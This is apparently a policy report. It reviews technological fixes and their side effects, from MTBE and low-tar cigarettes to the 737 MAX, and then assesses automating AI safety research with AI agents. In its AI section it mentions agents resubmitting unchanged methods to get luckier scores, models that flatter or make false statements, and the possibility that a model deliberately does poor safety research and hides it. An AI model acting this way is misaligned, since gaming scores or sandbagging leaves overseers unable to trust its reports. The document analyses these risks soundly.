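Leaded petrol was another of Midgley's technological fixes. In 1921 he found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites at the wrong moment. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes a one-day hearing in 1925 at which experts warned that lead would harm people's health, but the phase-out began only in the 1970s. Even then, the main political reason in the United States was to protect another device, the catalytic converter. New cars needed one to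 meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, and lead ruins the platinum in it, according to the Oxford Lead Symposium.

Refiners therefore needed something else to prevent knocking, and in 1979 American companies began to add methyl tertiary butyl ether, or MTBE. MTBE also contains oxygen, which helps petrol burn more completely. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require that petrol for the most polluted cities contain 2 percent oxygen by weight, and refiners could meet this requirement by making the petrol about 11 percent MTBE.

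MTBE dissolves easily in water, hardly sticks to soil and breaks down slowly. It reached groundwater through careless storage and leaking underground tanks, according to edie's *Environment Agency report on MTBE in groundwater*. The tanks had leaked before, but the other ingredients of petrol mostly stayed closer to the leak. A litre of petrol that is 11 percent MTBE contains about 80 grams of it, and some people can taste or smell 5 micrograms in a litre of water. If all 80 grams dissolved, they could spoil 16 million litres, enough to fill six Olympic swimming pools.

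The contamination became widely known in 1996, 17 years after refiners started using MTBE, when Santa Monica, California, had to close wells that supplied about half its water. Officials had many chances to discover it sooner. Between 1989 and 1999, 14 government initiatives considered the possible harm from MTBE, and all proposed nearly the same research.

California's governor ordered an end to the use of MTBE on 25 March 1999. The state also asked the federal Environmental Protection Agency to excuse it from the oxygen rule. According to McGarity's legal history of MTBE, the agency refused, and a court overturned that refusal in 2003. Congress abolished the oxygen rule in 2005, and most American refiners switched to ethanol the following year. Europe did not follow, and *Gasoline ether oxygenate occurrence in Europe* (Stupp, Gass and colleagues, 2012) still describes MTBE and similar compounds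 as ingredients of some petrol there.

A fix can have a bad side effect and still leave people much better off, as the switch to unleaded petrol did. The average blood lead level of young American children fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to about 2 in 2000. MTBE deserves only part of the credit, because it was one of several ways to make petrol without lead.

### Filtered and low-tar cigarettes

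In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. Tobacco companies responded by adding filters. Fewer than 1 percent of American cigarettes had filters that year, but about half did by 1960. One early brand, Kent, used asbestos in its filter until 1956. Later, companies made tiny holes near the filter to let in air, which diluted the smoke and reduced the tar that reached the smoker.

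From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission measured tar with a machine that took one 35-millilitre puff a minute. Most smokers, however, want a certain amount of nicotine, so when the smoke is weaker they draw harder, puff more often or smoke more cigarettes. They also cover the ventilation holes in the filter with their fingers and lips without noticing. Suppose a cigarette gives half as much tar in the machine as an ordinary one. A smoker who takes puffs 50% larger, and a third more of them, gets about as much tar as from an ordinary cigarette, because 0.5 × 1.5 × 1.33 is about 1.

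Companies had evidence of this by the 1970s, but their advertisements continued to imply that lower-tar cigarettes were safer. One campaign presented the True brand as an alternative to quitting. Cigarettes that yielded 15 milligrams of tar or less in machine tests rose from 2 percent of American sales in 1967 to more than 80 percent in 1998. Public health officials at first encouraged the switch. In 1981 the Surgeon General advised smokers who would not quit to choose brands with less tar, but warned them not to compensate by smoking more.

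In 2001, about half a century after filters became popular, the National Cancer Institute reviewed the evidence and found no convincing sign that changes in cigarette design had made smoking much less deadly. A federal judge ruled in 2006 that the big American tobacco companies had deceived the public about low-tar cigarettes. From June 2010, the law barred them from calling a brand "light", "mild" or "low". They kept selling many of the same cigarettes, marked with colours instead.

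The National Cancer Institute's finding is consistent with filters removing something from smoke. The machine correctly measured a change in the cigarette, but people changed how they smoked, which roughly cancelled out the benefit. Many people who might have quit also switched to another brand instead, when quitting would have done them far more good.

### The 737 MAX and its software

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with Airbus's A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the nose tend to rise too easily. If the nose rises too far, the wings can stall and lose lift. Boeing's fix was software called MCAS, which automatically adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

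Changing the aircraft's shape might also have solved the problem, but software was cheaper and helped Boeing keep the MAX handling much like earlier 737s. That mattered to airlines because pilots who already flew the 737 could then switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

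Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed. During testing, engineers extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Yet it relied on a single sensor to measure the wing's angle to the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong, and do it again a few seconds after the pilot corrected it. The pilots' manuals did not explain the software.

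In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to such a fault in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that airline pilots would react within four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) criticises the company for not sharing the test result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

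In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA estimated that 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if nobody repaired the plane's MCAS software, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people, and regulators worldwide grounded the aircraft. It returned to service in the United States only after November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once for each event and can't overpower the pilot. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

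The House committee's Democratic majority wrote its report on the 737 MAX, so the report isn't a neutral source on who was to blame. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the report lists pressure to cut costs, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over its regulator. But Indonesian accident investigators also found fault with the single sensor and the assumptions about pilots.

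### Ground-proximity warnings

A crew can fly a working aircraft into a mountain because they don't know where the ground is. On 1 December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The engineer Don Bateman had already developed a ground-proximity warning system, which measures height above the ground by radio and sounds an alarm if the aircraft is descending or the ground is rising too fast. The FAA gave airlines about a year to install such systems in their large jets.

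Early ground proximity warning systems gave so many false alarms that pilots came to distrust them. In May 1978 a National Airlines crew approaching Pensacola, Florida, heard a genuine warning that they were descending too fast. The flight engineer switched the alarm off, and the captain took the silence to mean that the descent had slowed. The aircraft hit the water, and three passengers died.

The system also measured only the distance straight down, so it could give little warning of a steep slope ahead. When an Air New Zealand flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica in 1979, killing 257 people, the alarm had sounded about six seconds earlier. An American Airlines crew near Cali, Colombia, had about twice as much warning in December 1995 but still hit a mountain, and 159 people died.

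An enhanced version reached airlines in 1996. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn the crew about a minute before a collision. American regulators required most airliners to have the enhanced system by 2005. Crashes of this kind, once one of the main causes of death in airline accidents, have since become rare.

The device was one of several changes that helped. Controllers got their own alarms for aircraft that were too low, and pilots received better training. The TWA crash also changed how airlines shared information. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same ridge for much the same reason, and had reported it to their own company but not to other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which pilots of any airline could report such mistakes.

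### Scrubbers and acid rain

Coal-burning power stations release sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and falls with the rain. The acid kills fish in sensitive lakes, and the sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that damage people's lungs and hearts. Part of the acid rain problem in the United States came from an earlier fix. After the Clean Air Act of 1970 set limits on pollution near the ground, many power companies built taller chimneys. The number over 500 feet high rose from two in 1970 to more than 180 in 1985. Air near the power stations became cleaner, but the wind carried the sulphur to other states and to Canada.

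A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide from waste gas before the gas reaches the chimney. The usual kind sprays the gas with a mixture of water and crushed limestone, which captures more than 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide and turns it into a solid. In 1990 Congress limited total sulphur dioxide emissions from power stations, in two stages starting in 1995. It gave companies a fixed number of permits, each for one ton of sulphur dioxide, and let them trade the permits.

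Companies could meet the limit however they liked. Suppose one power station can remove sulphur for $200 a ton and another for $800, and each has to remove 10,000 tons. If both do so, they spend $10 million in total. If the cheaper one removes all 20,000 tons and sells its spare permits to the other, they spend $4 million and remove the same amount. In the first year, scrubbers accounted for a little under half of the reduction, and most of the rest came from burning lower-sulphur coal. Cheaper rail freight had made such coal from Wyoming affordable further east.

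Annual emissions from American power stations fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to less than 1 million in 2020. Later rules on other pollutants and a shift from coal to gas account for much of the fall since about 2005. The economists Richard Schmalensee and Robert Stavins, who reviewed the programme in 2013, pointed out that its greatest benefit was preventing deaths from breathing fine particles, which Congress had hardly considered. This was worth far more than the improvement in the health of lakes.

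Scrubbers remove pollutants from exhaust gas but leave some of them in waste water, which can contain arsenic, mercury and selenium. Power stations had been releasing some of this water into rivers. In 2009 the EPA acknowledged that its rules for this waste water, last revised in 1982, were out of date, and in 2015 it set specific limits. Scrubbers also don't remove carbon dioxide, and a company that has just paid hundreds of millions of dollars for one has a reason to keep burning coal.

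### The recovery of the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best-known success among environmental treaties, and technology was only part of it. Chemists found substitutes for CFCs, governments agreed on deadlines for phasing out the old chemicals, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. In November 2026 the parties to the treaty agreed on a budget of $695 million for this aid in 2027–2029. The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

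The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the chemicals that deplete it stay in the air for so long. The most common refrigerant CFC lasts about 100 years on average, so if all emissions of it stopped, 67 percent would remain after 40 years (exp(−40/100) ≈ 0.67). In *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

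The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. In 2025 the hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but in 2026 it was the largest in a decade, according to ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The difference was mostly due to weather, as an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica kept the air over a large area cold, which favours the reactions that destroy ozone. A NASA scientist told NOAA (2026), the American agency that monitors the atmosphere, that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their peak level of 2000.

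The treaty exempted chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected only about 0.5 percent to escape and thought production would decline. Instead, this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent of the chemicals escape. A study published in April 2026 estimated that the leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

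Measurements of the air can reveal problems that official reports miss. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there acted, and emissions soon fell. But the global network that monitors ozone is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). At their meeting in November 2026, the parties failed to agree on how to run additional stations in regions that have few. They still can't explain why the air contains more of one HFC than countries' reports imply.

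### Four ways a fix can cause trouble

In substitution, the replacement causes a harm of its own, as CFCs did. Changed behaviour includes risk compensation, which Peltzman looked for in drivers, and smokers inhaling more deeply. A hidden interaction occurs when a fix works as designed but combines badly with something around it, such as a faulty sensor or a leaking tank. A fix can also delay a better remedy by making the original problem seem less urgent.

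| Fix | Main mechanisms | Trouble it led to | From first wide use to recognition | What ended or reduced the trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lamp | Changed behaviour; delay | Work in seams with more gas | 1816 to 1835 | Shielded lamps, better ventilation, electric light |
| CFCs | Substitution | Loss of ozone, then warming from HFCs | 1930s to 1974 | Montreal Protocol and Kigali Amendment |
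| MTBE | Substitution; hidden interaction | Contaminated groundwater | 1979 to 1996 | State bans and the end of the oxygen rule |
| Low-tar cigarettes | Changed behaviour; delay | Little or no gain in health | 1950s to 2001 | Ban on misleading names; fewer smokers |
| MCAS | Hidden interaction | Two crashes | 2017 to 2018 | Grounding, new software and training |
| Ground-proximity warning | Changed behaviour | Crews who ignored or silenced alarms | 1975 to 1978 | Fewer false alarms and earlier warnings |
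| Scrubbers | Substitution; delay | Toxic waste water; longer use of coal | 1970s to 2009 | Limits on waste water; cheaper gas |
| Montreal Protocol | Substitution | More HFCs; leaks from exempt uses | 1990s to 2016 for HFCs | Kigali Amendment; the leaks continue |

The dates of recognition are approximate, because a few specialists usually knew before officials acted. Some cases also fit more than one description. MTBE might have done little damage in tanks that didn't leak, and the lamp might have killed fewer people if owners had also improved the ventilation.

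The same mechanisms caused side effects in both successful and failed fixes, so side effects alone are not enough to judge a fix. The ozone treaty led to more use of a greenhouse gas, and pilots learned to ignore alarms. But these problems were smaller than the benefits, and people found and reduced many of them.

### What separated success from failure

Independent testing seems to help, provided it measures the right thing. After each airliner crash, accident investigators could examine what the warning system had done and publish the result. Under the acid rain programme, power stations had to measure their emissions continuously and paid a fine for every ton they released without a permit. At Boeing, by contrast, a test revealed the danger in 2012, but the company kept the result from the regulator. Low-tar cigarettes were tested independently for decades, but the results misled people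 because the testing machine didn't inhale more to get enough nicotine, as smokers did.

Even honest testing has limits. Nobody in 1930 had a reason to ask what CFC refrigerants would do in the stratosphere, and the instruments that first detected them in ordinary air came decades later. With MTBE, officials repeatedly identified the research that was needed but did not get it done before the chemical was in millions of cars. Requiring tests before use would probably have helped with MTBE but not with CFCs, which only monitoring after release could have caught.

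Regulation contributed to both the successes and the failures. It put warning systems in aircraft and limited sulphur, but it also spread MTBE and gave official support to the tar numbers. One difference is that the acid rain programme limited pollution and let companies find the cheapest way to cut it, whereas the petrol rule specified an ingredient. But the FAA required airlines to install a particular kind of device, and that worked well. Specifying a device seems less risky when its effect is easy to see, as with an alarm that stops aircraft from hitting mountains. Such an alarm comes close to meeting Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules.

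Incentives also differed. An airline that ignores a good warning system may lose an aircraft, its crew and many of its customers. A tobacco company lost nothing when smokers inhaled more deeply, and it gained a customer whenever someone switched to its brand instead of quitting. Boeing fits this explanation less well. It had a great deal to lose from a crash, and eventually suffered those losses, but it had misjudged the danger and had strong commercial reasons to finish on time.

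The harder a mistake is to reverse, the more harm continues after people recognise it. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, and Boeing could rewrite the software, although the two crashes had already killed 346 people. Refiners could stop adding MTBE to petrol within months, but the MTBE already in groundwater remained there. CFCs were even harder to reverse, because they had spread through the whole atmosphere and nobody could collect them.

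Suppose two products each release one unit of pollution a year, and people discover the harm after 30 years and stop using both at once. Half of the first product's pollution disappears each year, so about one unit is left when they stop and almost none a decade later. The second product's pollution lasts 100 years on average, so about 26 units are left when they stop and 23.5 a decade later. A fix with long-lasting effects therefore needs more testing before use, and closer monitoring afterwards, than one whose effects end soon after people stop using it.

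In *MTBE in petrol as a substitute for lead*, Krayer von Krauss and Harremoës look for decisions that are robust and flexible enough to adapt as needs change. A government can follow this advice by trying a new additive in one region first, or by setting a date on which permission lapses unless the evidence supports renewing it. The drawback of a regional trial is that people elsewhere continue to suffer the original harm in the meantime. If American regulators had waited for perfect knowledge of every alternative before removing lead, more children would have grown up with brain damage.

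### Why eight cases give no failure rate

Five of these eight fixes went badly wrong, but this doesn't mean that five-eighths of all technological fixes do, because these cases are famous for what happened next. Historians are more likely to write about refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer than about a valve that stopped boilers from exploding and caused no further trouble.

Suppose engineers introduce 1,000 fixes and 50 fail. If historians write about 20 of the failures and 10 of the successes, two-thirds of the cases in their books will be failures, although the true failure rate is 5 percent. To infer the true rate from the books, a reader would need to know how likely historians were to write about each kind of case.

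The best-known collections of case studies are designed to gather ignored warnings that proved correct, so readers learn little from them about how often warnings are correct. The European Environment Agency's first volume drew twelve lessons from 14 cases, many of which involved clear evidence of hazards that authorities had ignored, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

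The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), includes a chapter on the opposite mistake, in which authorities acted against a danger that turned out not to be real. Its researchers examined 88 alleged examples and accepted only four. This is evidence against the view that regulators constantly overreact. But the researchers started with examples that critics had complained about, not with every warning that led to action, so the result doesn't show how often such action is mistaken.

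Successes can also be overcounted, because some apparent successes may be doing harm that nobody has noticed yet. In 1970, a list of successful fixes could have included CFCs, which had been protecting people from poisonous refrigerants for 40 years. Recent fixes are especially hard to judge, since harm took between 17 months and half a century to discover in the cases in this section.

To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to choose a group of fixes by adoption date, before anyone knew the results, and then follow every one. Medicine comes close to this. A 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that American regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. Regulators later took safety action on 71 of them, or 32 percent, withdrawing three and issuing serious new warnings about many others. Drugs are tested far more before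 approval than most technological fixes, and doctors watch for trouble afterwards, so these rates cannot be applied to fixes in general. But about a third of the drugs had a safety problem that the trials had missed or underestimated, and nearly all of those drugs were still worth keeping.

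## Whether AI systems can supply the missing safety research

AI developers hope to make up for the shortage of safety researchers by automating safety research, with AI systems doing most of the work under human direction. This is the industry's most direct attempt to repair a technology's harms with more of the same technology. It is too new to have a record like the safety lamp's, but researchers have begun to test parts of it.

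### The plan, step by step

OpenAI built its Superalignment team around this idea and pledged it a fifth of the compute the company then had. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. The team no longer exists, but the plan has spread, and *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* lists Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the developers that rely on a version of it. OpenAI also still relies on one. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says the company's first priority is to get through the next period of AI progress, partly by building an automated researcher and working with it on alignment.

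First, a developer trains a model that is good enough to do research but too weak to cause a catastrophe, and tests it until the staff trust it with the work. The staff then give it safety problems and check its results. They use the results that pass to align a more capable model, and if that model passes its own tests, it does the research in the next round.

If developers align each new model with help from one nearly as capable, nobody has to know today how to align a system far more intelligent than any human. But every step has to go well. If each has a 95 percent chance of doing so, ten in a row have a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

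If AI systems can do safety research, the shortage of human researchers would matter less, because developers can copy a trained model without having to find mentors for the copies. In an Anthropic study from August 2026, an AI researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for the experiments, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Chips would then be scarcer than people, so safety's share of compute would matter more than its share of staff.

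### Ten faults that researchers can already measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults in AI models to fix. The faults included agreeing with a user's false beliefs, making false statements despite having the correct information, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, the researchers chose a small, freely available model that showed it.

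Four agents surveyed the published research on a fault. Five others, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code, and the agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the outcome. The agents could read each other's findings before trying again. They were not allowed to copy a stronger model's answers or train on the test questions.

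The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that went from 60 to 80 percent would score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, which penalises a method that does badly on any one test. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.33. A method failed outright if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

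The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, their best method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This makes it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to pass particular tests. When they worked on only one test at a time, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

Most of the methods were variations on published ones. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, building on a technique from 2023. When the agents worked without the literature survey, they achieved 21 percent of the possible improvement instead of 29 percent. This was a single trial and so is weak evidence, but it suggests that the agents owed part of their success to people's earlier work on the problem.

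### Why the comparison with 28 researchers is indirect

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, with an average of 2.5 years. They proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults and could spend up to eight hours on each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

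Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. The agents could, and their result was the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which were bound to be lucky. If every method were equally good but random error shifted each score by about 5 points (one standard deviation), the best of 150 would look about 13 points better than it is. The best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per fault, would look only about 5 points better. In 26 of 1,601 attempts, agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and the researchers excluded those attempts.

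In another experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups had read the same survey of human research, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people decide what to measure, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

The last experiment came closest to the plan, because a weaker model helped to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Trained on only about 2,400 examples, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve the score on this kind of audit,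 whereas Anthropic's full training also had to address faults outside the ten. The two models were also nearly equal in general ability, so the result is weak evidence about whether the method would work across a larger gap.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a harder kind of task. They took the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had written those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

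One question, which is close to alignment, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and separate funds for chips.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

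Poor judgement seems to have been the main problem. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They had copies of the model review their drafts, and none of the roughly fifteen rounds led to a recommendation to accept. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims, although they needed a different approach.

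The reviewers did find a few minor results interesting, including that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their data. The agents often replaced exciting claims with duller ones that the evidence supported better.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approaches. But both papers broke the conference's page limit and would have been rejected without review for it, and the agents' own reviews had raised many of the same objections. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

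Claude Opus 4.8 did well in the Anthropic study and badly in this one. The most obvious difference is that it had a score to improve in the first study, while in the second it had to decide what would count as an answer. Sarewitz and Nelson's rule that a technological fix needs clear standards of success seems to apply to research done by AI systems too. Developers have since released stronger models, which may have better judgement, so the second result could soon be out of date.

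### Agents at work inside OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who kept four agents running for six hours each would use three. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the humans' total working time. By August, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

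eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that runs all night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May, but that too mostly measures engineering.

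OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It does not say how much of its agents' work is safety research, so outsiders can't tell from its figures whether agents are narrowing or widening the gap between safety and capabilities.

### When flawed research looks sound

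In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry that automated safety research could look convincing but contain serious errors nobody notices. The developer would then release a dangerous model in the belief that it was safe. This worries them more than research that fails openly, since the developer then knows that it has no solution and can stop. They argue that errors could go unnoticed because many alignment tasks have no clear test of success and are hard for people to judge.

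*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* compares the people in charge to a client who hires an expert without understanding the subject. The client doesn't know what to ask for and can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Hiring a better expert doesn't solve this, because the client still has to write the request and judge the result.

Defenders of the plan can reply that checking research is usually easier than doing it, and that today's alignment researchers would be well-informed judges of the agents' work. The human reviewers in the Kirgis study had no trouble recognising bad work. But they had spent months on the same questions, and few developers could prepare that thoroughly for every result their agents produce. If agents increase the amount of research tenfold, the same number of experts will have a tenth as long to check each result, so automation creates a need for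 more human safety researchers.

AI reviewers could do some of the checking. In the Kirgis study, they found many of the faults that the humans did, but they listed the serious ones among many trivial ones. Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

A second reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a safety case depends on 50 results, and after one check each has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 50 are right is 36 percent (0.98⁵⁰). A second, independent reviewer who catches four-fifths of the remaining errors would raise it to about 82 percent. If the second reviewer misses the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 36 percent.

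An AI system doing safety research may share the fault it is meant to fix. A model that tends to flatter people might write training examples that contain subtler flattery, and a copy of the same model might approve them. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to propose methods and to check the code. Their tests on unseen questions provided some protection, because passing them didn't depend on Claude's assessment of its own method. Developers could also use models from other companies as reviewers, though models trained on similar data may miss some of the same errors. A model might also do poor safety research on purpose and hide it, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that unintentional mistakes would be enough to make the plan fail.

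### Who gets the machines

A model that can do safety research can probably also do capabilities research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Critics of the plan to use AI for safety research ask why a developer that assigns most of its people to capabilities would assign its AI systems differently. When AI systems first become good enough to replace human researchers, the leading developer may be only a few months ahead of its rivals, which would give it a strong reason to use those systems to stay ahead.

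One reply is that safety's share of research may not need to change. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 60 of them in safety, and adds agents that do the work of another 9,000 in the same proportions. Safety research grows from the work of 60 people to the work of 600. But capabilities research also grows tenfold, so the benefit depends on how quickly safety problems get harder, as it does in any expansion that keeps the safety share fixed.

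Agents may also speed up safety research less than capabilities research. If agents can do a fraction *a* of a project almost instantly, and people do the rest at the usual pace, the project finishes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. If *a* were 0.9 for capabilities and 0.6 for safety, capabilities research would go 10 times as fast and safety research 2.5 times as fast. Giving the safety team more machines wouldn't help much, because its projects would be waiting for people.

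The fractions are invented, but Chen and colleagues expect a difference in this direction. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each needed half an hour of training, whereas some dangerous faults may appear only after a model has worked for days. They suggest that feedback is easier to get in capabilities research. Pachocki likewise writes that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in general intelligence.

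There is little evidence yet on how developers divide their agents' work. In the one week for which Anthropic published figures, safety made up a larger share of AI-driven research than of the company's research as a whole, which is mildly encouraging. OpenAI has shown how readily compute moves to other uses when a developer restricts one of them. In August it required researchers to run GPT-6 Astra in more secure conditions. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59 percent, but researchers made up about 85 percent of the difference by using more chips for other models. OpenAI's figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. When a developer restricts capabilities research, chips therefore move to safety research only if somebody decides to move them there.

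Pachocki also describes the pressure that critics have in mind. He writes that OpenAI is working towards self-improving AI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Yet he doesn't think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate this research. He also doubts that any developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing its models at full speed for much longer.

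### What would show that safety research is keeping pace

A useful next test would repeat the Kirgis study with dozens of unpublished safety questions and compare the results with those for capabilities questions of similar difficulty. The original researchers should review human papers alongside the agents' work, without knowing which are which. If they accepted the agents' work equally often for safety and capabilities questions, there would be much less reason to worry that safety research is harder to automate.

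Developers should also test how well their reviewers check safety results. They could plant known errors in the results and measure what proportion their staff and AI reviewers find. That proportion would need to hold steady as the agents became more capable and their mistakes more subtle. It would be especially reassuring if reviewers caught errors in work on problems that have no agreed test.

Agents would also have to handle faults that nobody has described yet. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict which new faults will appear in the next generation of AI, using only what researchers knew about the previous one. A developer could record such predictions before training a new model, then publish how many came true and which faults they missed. The developer could also check whether its repairs last through long training on other tasks, which Chen and colleagues did not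 test.

A lower failure rate would not be enough if AI systems were doing much more work. If agents worked ten times as many hours next year, and automated safety research cut the rate of serious failures per hour by 80 percent, there would still be twice as many serious failures (10 × 0.2 = 2). The rate would have to fall by 90 percent to keep the number of failures from rising, and by more to keep the total damage from rising if each failure did more damage.

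## Proposals for changing the split, and who would pay

Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors want a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but they don't say what developers should cut to fund it. Until a developer gets more chips, it can do more safety research only by doing less of something else. Depending on the proposal, customers, shareholders or taxpayers would pay, or people would wait longer for a better model.

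### Minimum shares for safety

A law could require every frontier developer to use a fixed share of its compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out a detailed version in *How to pace the US frontier* in August 2026. In its example, each developer would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it must publish, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research. A developer could also donate the safety compute to nonprofits. The group is confident that strict limits would be good once AI can do all of a developer's programming, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Until then, it suggests trials, especially of a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent.

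The one-third demand is much milder. Suppose a developer now uses 50 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. If the demand applied to research compute alone, the developer could meet it at the expense of customers or of capabilities research:

| | Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present split | 50% | 5% | 45% |
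| One-third of research compute, at customers' expense | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| One-third of research compute, at the expense of capabilities research | 36.7% | 18.3% | 45% |
| The AI Futures Project's minimums | 5% | 25% | 70% |

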